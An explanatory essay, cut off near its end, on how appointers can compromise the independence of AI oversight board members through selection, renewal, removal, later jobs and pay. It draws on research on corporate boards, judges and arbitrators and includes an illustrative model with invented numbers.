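# Independence of AI Oversight Board Members from Those Who Appoint Them

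## How a board member can come to depend on an appointer

An AI oversight board judges whether a company or government is building or using artificial intelligence safely. A few boards can block a decision, but many can only investigate, advise and publish. A board is useful to outsiders only if its members report what they find, even when it embarrasses their appointer, the person or body that chooses them or decides whether they stay. The appointer is often also the overseen party, the company or government whose conduct the board judges.

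A hypothetical board member has concluded that the company that appointed her tested its new model badly. The company wants to release the model and would rather she didn't publish her finding. The board's charter allows her to publish, and nobody has threatened her. But her term ends next year, and the company will decide whether to reappoint her. It might also be able to end her current term early. She has no permanent post to go back to, and the company's executives know most of the people who could offer her one. Her board fee covers a good part of her rent. She may also reflect that the company picked her over candidates with a more combative record.

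### Five ties

Her situation contains all five ties through which an appointer can influence a member. Selection happens before she takes office. Renewal matters if her term is renewable, meaning that the appointer may appoint her again when it ends; a single, non-renewable term eliminates this tie. Removal is the power to end her term early, either at will, with no reason given, or only for cause, on grounds that a law or charter lists in advance, such as misconduct or incapacity. Later jobs are posts that the appointer can offer her, recommend her for or keep her out of after she leaves. Pay is the money she receives for her work on the board.

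Any of these ties can influence a board member without a threat. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) examines companies in which one shareholder has enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Independent directors at these companies are supposed to protect the other investors when the controller's interests diverge from theirs, but they cannot join the board or stay on it without the controller's support. Some threats are open. In litigation over Dole Food, a court described how the controlling shareholder threatened a director who opposed his deal. But Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that the pressure exists even without open threats, since a controller with good lawyers would give some other reason for dropping a difficult director. An investigator who looks only for threats will therefore usually miss this pressure.

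An appointer can also reward a board member quietly. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Beyond Beholden* (2019) describes what happened to the directors of M&F Worldwide after its controlling shareholder, Ronald Perelman, bought out the other investors through his company MacAndrews & Forbes. Paul Meister had chaired the committee of four nominally independent directors that negotiated the offer. Three months after the deal closed, he received an invitation to join the board of Scientific Games, of which Perelman then owned 34 percent, and in 2014 he became president of MacAndrews & Forbes. This doesn't prove that Meister negotiated softly or expected anything, but directors on later committees of this kind can see that similar positions may follow.

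### Lenient people and people under pressure

Suppose a board has approved every product that came before it. The appointer may have chosen members who sincerely think such products are safe, which is a selection effect. Or the members may have had doubts but kept quiet because of what the appointer might do next, which is an incentive effect. The two boards look the same from outside but need different remedies. Limiting members to a single term removes the incentive to seek reappointment, but it won't change the decisions of members who never had doubts.

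Political scientists make the same distinction when they study how elections control politicians. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, separates selecting good politicians from sanctioning poor performance. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, modelled voters who watch an incumbent's performance and decide whether to replace her. In the model, some politicians always make an effort, while others are opportunists who may shirk. Where conditions favour incentives, the prospect of replacement can sustain effort, although the model also allows outcomes with some shirking in the long run. Where conditions are worse for incentives, opportunists never become fully disciplined, and elections control politicians mainly through selection.

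An appointer who prefers a quiet board can use reappointment to get one in two ways. Members may hold back criticism to keep their seats, and the appointer can decline to renew those who speak up until quiet people fill the board. If a board's members have all served several terms, either effect or both may explain why it is mild.

Fear of losing a seat and loyalty to the person who first gave it are hard to tell apart in real data. Shepherd (2009), in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, tried to separate them using virtually every American state supreme court decision from 1995 to 1998, more than 28,000 cases and 470 justices. In some states the governor decides whether a judge keeps her seat. Judges in those states were about 7 percentage points more likely to vote for a litigant from the executive branch than judges who face only an unopposed yes-or-no vote, which about 99 percent of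 judges win. That gap alone could reflect either motive.

Shepherd therefore turned to California and New Hampshire, where the governor makes the first appointment but doesn't have the same control over whether the judge stays. These judges were about 12 points less likely than the comparison group to favour the executive, although they should have favoured it too if loyalty explained the gap. Among judges who needed the governor's reappointment, support for executive litigants rose by about 1.6 points with each year that the decision came closer, whereas loyalty should be strongest just after the appointment. The extra support disappeared in a judge's last term before compulsory retirement.

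The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the timing result, because California and New Hampshire may differ from the other states in many ways. Shepherd could not control for each state separately, since states mostly kept the same retention method throughout the four years. Together, the two results are decent evidence of a moderate incentive effect. They don't rule out a selection effect as well, since a governor may also choose judges who already share the government's outlook.

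Gratitude can also make a member dependent on the appointer. Bebchuk and Hamdani point out that people often feel some obligation to whoever gave them a position. A grateful member finds it awkward to publish criticism of the appointer, even if she was not lenient when chosen and fears nothing now. Longer terms and stricter removal rules do little to reduce this sense of obligation.

### Independence from whom

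A board member can be independent of her appointer and still depend on the organisation she oversees. For example, a ministry might appoint an expert to a panel that judges AI companies, and she might hope to work for one of them afterwards. She can easily defy the minister, but she will find it hard to criticise that company. If the company had appointed the panel itself, it would have influence over her both as her appointer and as a possible employer.

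As of late 2026, AI developers have set up or helped set up bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, OpenAI's boards and Meta's Oversight Board. The company or its founders typically chose the first members, and sitting members often have a say in choosing the next, so some of these boards are partly or wholly self-selecting. Governments appoint the members of other bodies: the UN General Assembly appoints a scientific panel on AI, the European Commission picks the experts who advise it under the EU's AI Act, and the US executive branch staffs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Department of Commerce.

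Research on regulators suggests that an agency's independence from politicians can conflict with its independence from the firms it regulates. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, measure the two separately and find that they are related. They argue that an agency cannot serve both politicians and industry, so one with little independence from politicians should have a good deal of independence from industry. A government AI panel's independence from AI companies is therefore no evidence that it is independent of the ministry, and may even come with less independence from the ministry.

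Fearon defines a person as accountable to another when she has an understood obligation to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish her for how she does it. A board needs some accountability, because without it nobody could act against a member who skips meetings, leaks trade secrets or takes money from the overseen party. But a power to punish laziness can usually also be used to punish candour, and the appointer will describe both uses in the same words. In *Packages of judicial independence*, Jackson argues that courts need independence to secure the rule of law and some form of accountability to make judicial review legitimate in a democracy. She treats the rules on selection, tenure and removal as parts of one package that shapes how independent judges are.

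Bebchuk and Hamdani propose keeping some directors accountable, but to the outside investors they are meant to protect. They argue that these investors should have at least a veto over the directors' appointment, re-election and dismissal, and that the directors should vet decisions in which the controller has a conflict of interest. The idea transfers only partly to AI. A company has a register of shareholders who can vote, but there is no register of the people an unsafe AI system might harm, so someone has to choose who represents them and thereby becomes another appointer.

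An independent board can still do its job badly. Gilardi and Maggetti describe Britain's Financial Services Authority as independent in law and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff and substantial powers, but critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

### Protection on paper and in practice

Formal independence, the protection that a law, charter or contract gives members, is fairly easy to measure. The index that Gilardi and Maggetti describe covers how long the term lasts, who appoints, who can dismiss and how, whether the term is renewable, whether the official may hold other public offices, where the budget comes from, and what legal powers the agency has. It includes most of the five ties but largely omits later jobs in the regulated industry. Those appear in a separate list of signs of independence in practice, as the frequency of the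 "revolving door" between agency and industry. A board can therefore score well on formal independence even if its members spend their last year looking for work with the people they oversee.

Such rules may not predict behaviour. *The Semi-Autonomous Administrative State* (2019), published in The Regulatory Review, argues that limits on removal may or may not give an American agency more autonomy. Gilardi and Maggetti compared formal independence with independence in practice across 16 European regulators and found a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority acted more freely than their statutes would suggest, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency acted less freely.

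That is weak evidence that formal rules don't matter. With 16 observations and an error of that size, the true slope could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.3, which includes both no relationship and a one-for-one relationship. Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used new data on who became chief executive of Western European agencies as a proxy for actual independence from politics. They found that formal independence was an important determinant, together with the rule of law and the number of "veto players", the political actors who must consent to a change of policy. But their proxy is based on appointments to the top job, and a politically neutral appointee may still be unwilling to publish bad news.

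The findings can be reconciled if protections work in combination. Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, found that rules on the selection and removal of judges were the only formal protections that improved judicial independence in practice, and that they did so jointly. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions could check the executive. It makes sense that one rule alone would often fail. If a charter forbids dismissal without cause, an appointer can still wait for an unwanted member's term to end.

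### An illustrative model

A small model can show how the ties add up. It is only an illustration and all its numbers are invented. Let I be the value that the member puts on speaking: her conscience, her professional pride, her concern for people whom the AI system might hurt. She publishes if I is greater than her expected loss, which is the sum of

- the fall in her chance of renewal × the value of another term,
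- the rise in her chance of removal × the value of the remaining term,
- the fall in her chance of a later job × the value of that job.

In this example, I is 50. Publishing would cut the board member's chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, and another term is worth 100 to her. It would also raise her chance of removal by 10 points, when the rest of her term is worth 60, and lower her chance of a later job worth 150 by 10 points.

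| Situation | Renewal | Removal | Later job | Expected loss | With I = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable term | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | 61 | Silent |
| Single term | none | 6 | 15 | 21 | Speaks |
| Single term, and she needs a job | none | 6 | 0.4 × 150 = 60 | 66 | Silent |

The member stays silent if her term is renewable. Limiting her to a single term removes the largest part of what she would lose by speaking, so she speaks. But a member who cannot be reappointed has to think sooner about her next job, and if the appointer has influence over that job, her total loss from speaking rises to 66, slightly more than before the reform. A designer who removes one source of dependence therefore has to check how the change affects the others.

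Pay has no separate line because it affects dependence through the value of the seat. If a higher fee doubled the value of both the remaining term and another one, the loss under a renewable term would rise from 61 to 107. So although generous pay may attract better candidates and make them less anxious about money, it also gives them more to lose.

The model is crude. It counts some losses twice, since a member who loses her seat early cannot also lose her renewal. The probabilities are her own guesses, and one well-publicised dismissal could raise them for every member. The model also assumes that she either publishes or keeps silent, when she could soften the wording or delay until the product is out.

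Economists use principal-agent theory to study how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act in its interest when it cannot watch everything the agent does or write a contract for every case. They usually treat the agent's dependence on the principal as a solution, because rewards and penalties keep the agent working for the principal. An oversight board is a variant in which this dependence can be a problem, because the appointer controls the rewards but the member is supposed to serve other people. Stronger incentives to please the appointer may therefore lead the member to serve those people less well.

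The later-job item comes closest to what economists call career concerns. In Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), employers learn about a person's ability from her performance, and her future wage depends on what they have learned. She therefore has a reason to take unseen actions that make today's performance look better. Whether this helps or harms the firm depends on how well her return from a good reputation lines up with the firm's financial return. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the original, and the results stayed qualitatively the same.)

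A board member's willingness to speak depends on who her future employers will be. If they are the overseen party and its friends, a reputation for tact is worth money, which gives her a reason to stay silent. If they are universities, newspapers or rival companies, a reputation for bluntness might help her more. The member in the earlier example needs a job and faces a loss of 66 if she publishes. If publishing also raised her chance of an equally good job elsewhere by 20 percentage points, she would gain 0.2 × 150 = 30. Her net loss would fall to 36, which is small enough that she would speak, even though she needs work as badly as before.

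So far I has been taken as given, but the appointer also influences it by choosing the member. A member with an I of 10 stays silent even under the single term that allowed her colleague to speak, and one with an I of 80 speaks in every row of the table. With no job worries, moving from a renewable to a single term changes the behaviour only of people whose I lies between 21 and 61. An appointer who wants a quiet member and can tell candidates apart will look for someone below 21, and will have more reason to search carefully once the charter has removed the power to renew.

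## How the choice of members affects a board before it meets

An appointer who wants a lenient board can start with the job description. Suppose an AI developer's charter for a safety board requires members to have ten years' experience building commercial software. The requirement sounds reasonable, but it excludes most academic critics, consumer lawyers and former regulators before the company considers any individual candidates. The company's executives then list candidates, largely people they know. They read what the candidates have published, ask former colleagues about them and take each one to lunch. By then the executives can guess who would vote to delay a release, and they leave those people off the board.

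Nobody has threatened or bribed anyone, and every member can honestly say she votes her conscience. Secure tenure would change little, because these members have no criticism that they are afraid to voice. It may even prolong the problem, since a stricter chief executive who took over later could not replace the lenient members until their terms ended. Secure tenure does help when the appointer has misjudged a member, because one who turns out tougher than expected can stay. Its value therefore depends partly on how well appointers can predict what members will do.

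### How well appointers predict

American securities arbitration offers unusually good evidence on how the choice of members affects decisions. Customers in a dispute with their stockbroker normally must use arbitration instead of going to court. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which runs the system, generates a random list of arbitrators, and each side can strike a limited number of names. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied roughly 5,000 disputes from 1998 to 2019. The identity of the arbitrator explained an additional 36 percent of the variation in awards, beyond the characteristics of the case. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of what the customer had claimed, or $33,600 less in the median case.

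In disputes between brokerage firms and their customers, arbitrators who favoured the industry were 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who favoured consumers. Both sides can strike candidates, and if they knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike the people most hostile to it, leaving someone in the middle. But the firms reportedly keep private rankings, while most customers have never met an arbitrator. The firms' advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer hired a specialist lawyer.

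Candidates also adapt to what appointers want. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties choose them, so they have a reason to be slightly friendlier to the industry than their rivals. Egan and colleagues used a model to separate the effect of this competition from that of the firms' skill at striking names. They estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by 8 percentage points, or $60,000. About 60 percent of that difference is due to the firms' skill and 40 percent to competition, which makes the whole pool of arbitrators friendlier to the industry. An AI researcher who hopes for a board seat may likewise soften her public criticism years before any appointer considers her.

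The brokerage firms had this advantage even though they controlled neither the qualifications for arbitrators nor the list of candidates. A developer that appoints its own safety board controls both, much as a company does when it picks its auditor. But the developer would probably predict its candidates' decisions less accurately than a brokerage firm predicts an arbitrator's, because arbitrators leave a long record of awards in dollars, while most AI experts have never voted on whether to release a model.

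### Why success weakens a board

Chief executives usually have a say in choosing company directors, but directors do sometimes fire chief executives. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) explain both facts with a bargaining model in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. The sitting directors use the company's results to revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability, much as employers do in Holmström's model of career concerns. When a seat falls vacant, the directors and the executive negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill it. The executive would prefer someone who monitors him less, and his bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with possible replacements.

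Suppose, for example, that the directors think an executive is worth 100 to the company and the best available successor is worth 95. He can demand concessions worth up to 5 before they would rather replace him. If several good years raise their estimate of him to 130, he can demand up to 35. He may take some of this as pay and some as a friendlier director, who monitors him less closely. The board therefore becomes less independent as he succeeds. An executive with poor results has little bargaining power.

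In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) tested predictions of this kind on company data from 1920 to 2011. Board independence rose when the chief executive changed, then fell the longer the new one stayed, and it fell more steeply after strong performance. This fits the model, although they also report that bargaining models of this type miss important elements.

Shareholders may not mind the decline much. In the model, the board monitors to find out whether the executive is any good, and after several successful years it has less left to find out. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, distinguish assessing managers' ability from watching what they actually do, and a safety board's job is closer to the latter. A developer's rising revenue is poor evidence that its next AI model is safe, but it would still give the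 chief executive more influence over who fills vacancies on the board.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director "co-opted" if she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. They measure a board's co-option as the share of its directors who are co-opted. Their sample covers companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69 percent of directors counted as independent under the usual definition, but 47 percent were co-opted. Over a chief executive's tenure, co-option rose while the share of independent directors stayed about the same, so an outsider who counted only independent directors would have missed the change.

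A board that monitors well should be more likely to dismiss the chief executive after the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this response weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option rose by one standard deviation, which is about three seats on a board of ten. The same rise was associated with about 7 percent more pay for the chief executive, or $345,000 a year. The overall share of independent directors had no detectable effect on dismissals. But when Coles and colleagues divided independent directors by when they joined, a larger share who predated the executive was associated with a stronger response to poor performance, and a larger share who arrived later with a weaker one.

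Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so the study counted any departure before age 60 as forced. This measure is crude, because some of those executives must have left willingly.

Causation is harder to establish, because a company in decline might appoint pliable directors and also tolerate a bad executive without the first causing the second. Coles and colleagues therefore compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between companies. They also controlled for how long the executive had served, because co-option rises with tenure. Something else that changed inside a company at the same time could still explain the link.

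To do this, Coles and colleagues used rules that the American stock exchanges adopted in 2002, which required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive took office. Co-option therefore rose at these companies for a reason that had little to do with the chief executive's performance. Other reforms in the same period affected monitoring at every company, so Coles and colleagues tried to remove their influence by subtracting the change in co-option's effect at companies that already met the requirement.

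The pay result held up well in this test. The dismissal result kept its sign but was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the estimate rose from 2.0 to 8.9, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −1 to 19. The jump probably reflects a noisy test more than a larger effect. So there is good evidence that boards made up largely of members who joined after the executive are more lenient with that executive, but weaker evidence that those members cause the leniency. The study can't separate a selection effect from an incentive effect. *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings* (2023) also points to the social norm of reciprocity, which is close to the gratitude that Bebchuk and Hamdani describe.

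The 2002 rules were meant to make boards more independent, but companies complied by adding directors while the sitting executive was in office. A law that required AI developers to fill most of a safety board with "independent" members could easily have the same result.

*The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that co-option promotes innovation in companies, apparently because managers who worry less about dismissal are more willing to take risks. But Miah (2025), summarising newer research, links co-opted directors to higher executive pay and poor financial performance. Even if the favourable finding is right, it should concern anyone designing a safety board, because such a board exists partly to make managers worry about the risks they take.

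### Knowing who appointed you

In international arbitration, each side usually appoints one member of the panel. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, ran an experiment with professional arbitrators to separate loyalty to an appointer from the selection effect. The arbitrators read a short description of an imaginary dispute and decided how the two sides should share the costs of the proceedings. Some, chosen at random, were told that one of the parties had appointed them, while others had a "blind" appointment and did not know who had chosen them.

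Puig reported the results of the experiment in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post. Among 266 participants, those who knew that a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the appointer's skill at finding sympathetic people cannot explain the gap.

A company might therefore choose its safety board purely for competence and still get members who lean towards it. On an arbitration panel, the other side's appointee leans the opposite way, which offsets some of the bias. If the company appoints the whole board, all the members lean towards the company.

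The 20-point figure may not apply to a decision about publishing a safety finding. The dispute was imaginary, and arbitrators have a lot of discretion over how to divide costs. The experiment also tested individuals, who might behave differently after arguing with colleagues. The participants work in a system where the parties to a dispute appoint arbitrators, and some may have acquired the habit of pleasing whoever appoints them. If so, the result partly reflects past incentives as well as loyalty.

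Puig proposes hiding the appointer's identity, though he acknowledges in *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* that this has limits and practical problems. It cannot work if a board has only one appointer. With two or three, an intermediary could conceal which of them proposed a member, but the member might guess.

### The case for a friendly board

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management. In their model, a company board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. He likes the advice and dislikes the interference, but the board needs his information for both.

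In the 2005 working paper by Adams and Ferreira, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the projects open to the company and decides whether to tell the board. The board gathers evidence and decides how hard to monitor. With some probability the monitoring succeeds and the board imposes the project it prefers; otherwise the executive chooses, after hearing the board's advice. A more independent board monitors harder, so the executive runs a greater risk of losing control by sharing information with it. If the board is too independent, he keeps the information to himself, so shareholders may gain by electing a less independent one.

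This is a serious objection to a tough safety board, which usually depends on the developer for test results and incident reports. Adams and colleagues make a similar point about company directors, who can rarely detect wrongdoing directly and rely on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Suppose an independent board hears about 30 percent of safety problems and acts on 90 percent of those, so that it deals with 27 percent of all problems. A friendly board that hears about 80 percent and acts on only 40 percent of those deals with 32 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a friendly board can deal with more problems than an independent one.

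The argument is strongest where the developer and the board want the same thing. If engineers have noticed a flaw and want help fixing it, a board they trust will probably hear about it sooner. But if executives know about the flaw and want to release the AI system anyway, they can tell a friendly board because they expect it to do nothing. The information then has little value to anyone outside the company. The executive in the model also shares information partly to get good advice, and a board that only passes judgement has less to offer him.

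Adams and Ferreira also assume that the board can't usefully punish an executive for staying silent. Part-time directors may not know what to ask for, and a silent executive may have nothing to report. A safety board with technical staff and a legal right to see test results is in a better position. If this access raised the share of problems the independent board hears about from 30 to 60 percent, it would deal with 54 percent of all problems, well above the friendly board's share.

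Their alternative is to separate advising from monitoring, as some European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board. The executive can then seek advice without strengthening the people who monitor him. A developer could similarly keep a friendly group of advisers and a separately chosen safety board, provided that the safety board had its own access to information. Giving the board that access seems better than choosing lenient members.

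### Changing who chooses

Giving several appointers a say should make it harder for any one of them to fill a board with sympathisers. A developer, a ministry and a consumer group might each have a veto over candidates. Older studies reviewed by Egan and colleagues found that arbitrators in disputes between employers and unions decided cases in much the same way as one another. Both sides knew the arbitrators well, so anyone known to favour one side had trouble getting past the other. But a consumer group will usually know far less about AI researchers than a developer does. In the arbitration model, letting each side strike more candidates made consumers worse off, because firms used the extra strikes better. Customers did better with a specialist lawyer, and the weaker appointers to a board would similarly need money to research candidates.

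Board members may also decide a case wrongly to avoid looking biased to appointers who know their record. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, show that this can happen with arbitrators whose past decisions are public. Similarly, a board member who has objected to three releases in a row might let a dangerous fourth one through to seem balanced.

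Outside nominators, such as a group of universities, can draw up a shortlist from which the appointer picks. The UN's scientific panel on AI also involves a shortlist. With outside nominators, the appointer doesn't control the list but still makes the final choice, so a longer list makes it easier to pick someone lenient. If one qualified candidate in five is lenient and the nominators ignore leniency, the chance that the list includes at least one lenient person is 49 percent with three names and 89 percent with ten. The nominators may also defer to the appointer. The American stock exchanges reduced chief executives' direct role in nominations after 2002, but Coles and colleagues think executives probably kept some influence, at least by approving the list of candidates, whom shareholders almost always elect.

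Under a supermajority rule, each new member might need approval from six of nine people, so any four can block a candidate who is obviously on the company's side. But four people close to the company can also block a known critic. The candidates who are approved will often be those with the shortest public records, who may be competent but have given no sign of whether they would speak up. The vote may also deadlock, which helps anyone who wants the seat to stay empty.

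When a board chooses its own new members, the original appointer has no say in later rounds. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors in roughly this way. Coles and colleagues' results give some support to the idea, since the directors who monitored best were independent ones whom the current chief executive had no part in choosing. But people tend to recruit others like themselves, so if the company picked a lenient first group, the board could stay lenient for decades without the company doing anything more, and nobody outside the board would have the power to correct it. The rule also doesn't stop members from quietly asking the chief executive what he thinks of a candidate, particularly if he has been successful and they want to stay on good terms with him.

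Selection by lot does the most to stop an appointer from predicting how members will decide. The $60,000 gain that Egan and colleagues estimate comes from removing the parties' influence over the choice, and it includes the benefit of arbitrators no longer competing to please the firms. A member chosen by lot also has nobody to thank for her seat. But someone still has to choose the pool, and a developer that wrote the qualifications could tilt it as easily as it tilted the list. The draw can also produce a lenient board by chance. If 30 percent of the pool is lenient, a five-member board will have a lenient majority about 16 percent of the time. With fifteen members the figure drops to about 5 percent, although it may be hard to find enough people who can read a safety evaluation and don't work for a developer.

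## Renewable terms and the wish to be reappointed

A member chosen by lot owes her seat to nobody, but if her term is renewable, she may soon want another term from whoever grants it. Renewable terms are rare for judges. Hermansen and Naurin's *Holding Judges To Account* describes them as the strongest form of judicial accountability that democracies under the rule of law have accepted. Almost all American state supreme courts and several international courts do use them, and these courts supply most of the evidence on how the wish for reappointment affects decisions.

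### When the pressure is greatest

If an appointer gives a decision half as much weight for every year that has passed since, a critical report in the last year of a six-year term counts in full, while one from the first year counts for only 1/32 as much. A member who criticises the appointer early also has years to repair the relationship. The pressure should therefore be weakest just after an appointment and peak shortly before the decision on reappointment. The American judges Shepherd studied followed this pattern, favouring the governor's side more each year as reappointment approached.

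The length of the term also matters. If the wish to be reappointed puts serious pressure on members only in their last two years, that pressure covers half of a four-year term but less than a quarter of a nine-year one. A developer that controls its own timetable could exploit this by holding back a contentious AI model until three of its board's five members are waiting to hear about renewal. This would be harder if the members' terms ended in different years.

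An appointer can punish a member for her vote only if it knows, or thinks it knows, how she voted. When seven members divide 4–3 in secret and publish one unsigned text, the appointer knows only that each of them had a 57 percent chance of being in the majority. Publishing the names removes that doubt. But secrecy does little to protect members of a small board. A unanimous decision reveals every vote, and when the board divides, an appointer who has read a draft or heard the members' questions can often guess who voted which way.

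Declining to renew a few members can be enough to influence the others. Suppose each member of a seven-person board thinks that criticism would lower her chance of renewal by 5 percentage points, and that another term is worth 100 units to her. Her expected loss from speaking is 5 units. The appointer then declines to renew one outspoken member, and the other six raise their estimate to 30 points. Each now expects to lose 30 units by speaking, although nobody has threatened any of them. Declining to renew a member is awkward for the appointer, but it need not do so again while the others remember the first refusal.

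A high renewal rate is therefore no proof that an appointer tolerates criticism.

### The Strasbourg reform

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 states and has one judge from each. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Procedure for the election of judges* (2025), a government nominates three candidates and the Assembly elects one. When a chamber of the court hears a case against a state, that state's judge sits on it automatically. She therefore regularly votes on whether the government that nominated her has violated someone's rights.

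Before 2010, judges at the European Court of Human Rights served six-year terms and could stand again only if their government put them back on its list of candidates, so a government could end a judge's career at the court by leaving her off. In June 2010, Protocol 14, an amendment to the European Convention on Human Rights, replaced these terms with single nine-year ones.

Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, analysed judges' dissents from before the reform. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party to the case. He found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias, and was fairly positive about the court's impartiality overall.

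The favouritism could also be a selection effect, since governments seem to choose judges who share their outlook. Voeten's *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, an earlier study of the same court, used dissents to place judges on a scale from restraint to activism, meaning roughly how ready they were to rule against states. Neither a judge's legal culture nor her country's human rights record explained her position on it. Governments keener on European integration tended to appoint more activist judges.

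The 2010 reform allows a better test because it changed the rules for judges who were already on the court. A judge who took office in 2007 was eligible for another term in 2009 but no longer eligible in 2011. In *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen set out to use this change to test whether the chance of reappointment affects impartiality. His completed analysis found that removing the chance significantly reduced judges' tendency to favour the states that had nominated them. A selection effect cannot easily explain this result, because governments had selected these judges before the reform.

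The timing of the reform also helps isolate its effect. States had agreed on Protocol 14 in 2004, but it could not take effect until Russia ratified it in early 2010, and there is no obvious reason why the judges' attitudes should have changed at the same time. Some judges may have anticipated the reform and changed their behavior early, but this would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

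Other changes in 2010 are a bigger problem for comparing votes before and after that year. Protocol 14 extended the terms of sitting judges, bringing first terms up to nine years and adding two years to later ones. Judges therefore gained time in office when they lost the chance of reappointment, and the extra time may also have made them bolder. The protocol also let single judges and committees of three deal with more of the routine cases. The cases left for full chambers were probably harder on average, so the comparison may partly be between different kinds of case.

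The politics around the court were also changing. Stiansen's *Broadening the Margin of Appreciation* describes strong public criticism and threats of withdrawal by important member states, beginning in the mid-2000s, and cites evidence that the court became less likely to rule against established democracies. If judges in general were becoming more deferential, that trend would tend to hide a gain in independence. It would exaggerate the gain only if a state's own judge became less deferential than her colleagues for some other reason.

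Stiansen points out that governments can also reward a loyal judge with other posts. But favouritism fell after reappointment ended, which suggests that these rewards did not fully replace the prospect of reappointment.

Votes may not show the full effect of reappointment, because a judge may vote against her government but keep her criticism mild. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) therefore examines the arguments in separate opinions, which judges may write to explain a disagreement or add reasons. After single terms were introduced, judges wrote more of these opinions. More of the opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their state on how to correct it.

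The growth in the number of opinions could explain why more were critical, but not why fewer defended the state. Some of the change may still come from newer judges with different habits. The finding matters for AI oversight because a board member who fears losing her seat rarely has to declare a dangerous system safe. She can instead agree that a problem exists but describe it as an isolated fault.

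Renewable terms may put more pressure on some members than on others. *Gender and judging revisited* (2024), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, also uses the Strasbourg reform. It found that women on the court were more likely than men to support the government that appointed them, but only while they could be reappointed. The preprint attributes this to the bias women face in selection throughout their careers, which makes them more inclined to support whoever controls their appointment. If so, a board that recruits people who have had trouble getting senior posts should be especially wary of renewable terms.

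At the European Court of Human Rights, only one judge in a chamber of seven comes from the state being sued. When a developer appoints the safety board that oversees it, every member may depend on the developer for another term. Suppose that each of seven members has a 60 percent chance of voting for a critical finding, that they decide independently, and that the wish for another term lowers this chance to 50 percent. If it affects one member, the chance of a critical majority falls from 71 to 68 percent. If it affects all seven, the chance falls to 50 percent. A member's tie to the party under review could therefore change many more outcomes on a company's board than at the court.

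### When voters decide

Trial judges in Pennsylvania serve ten-year terms and then face a retention election, in which they run unopposed and voters choose whether to keep them. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 criminal cases from the state in the 1990s and found that judges imposed longer sentences as their next election approached. They attributed 1,818 to 2,705 years of extra imprisonment to this pattern, an average of about 30 to 45 days per case.

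Huber and Gordon explain the pattern by what voters notice. Most people know little about the sentences a judge gives, but they may hear about an offender who received a light sentence and then committed another crime. They are much less likely to hear about someone who spent two unnecessary years in prison. A judge who wants to keep her seat therefore has reason to err on the side of harshness, even if voters who knew all the facts would prefer the correct sentence.

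Election dates follow from the length of the term, so a judge can't schedule her election to suit her cases. But lawyers also know the dates. If defendants tried to avoid a judge who was about to face voters, or accepted different plea bargains, some of the change could come from a different mix of cases reaching sentencing. The study is still good evidence that a distant and poorly informed reappointer can influence experienced professionals.

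Voters differ from a company in what they want and how much they know. They are not normally a party to the case, and they can't quietly let a judge know what would please them. A company reads everything its board produces and usually gains from leniency. If the public could renew or dismiss members of an AI safety board, the members might become very strict after a widely reported accident but neglect a danger that had never made the news. Public reappointment would make members less dependent on the company but more dependent on people who see only a small and unrepresentative part of their work.

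### Two refusals

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Its seven members served four-year terms that the WTO's member governments could renew once. Reappointment required consensus, so any government could block it. Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor, joined in 2012 and was eligible for a second term in 2016, but that May the United States refused to support his reappointment.

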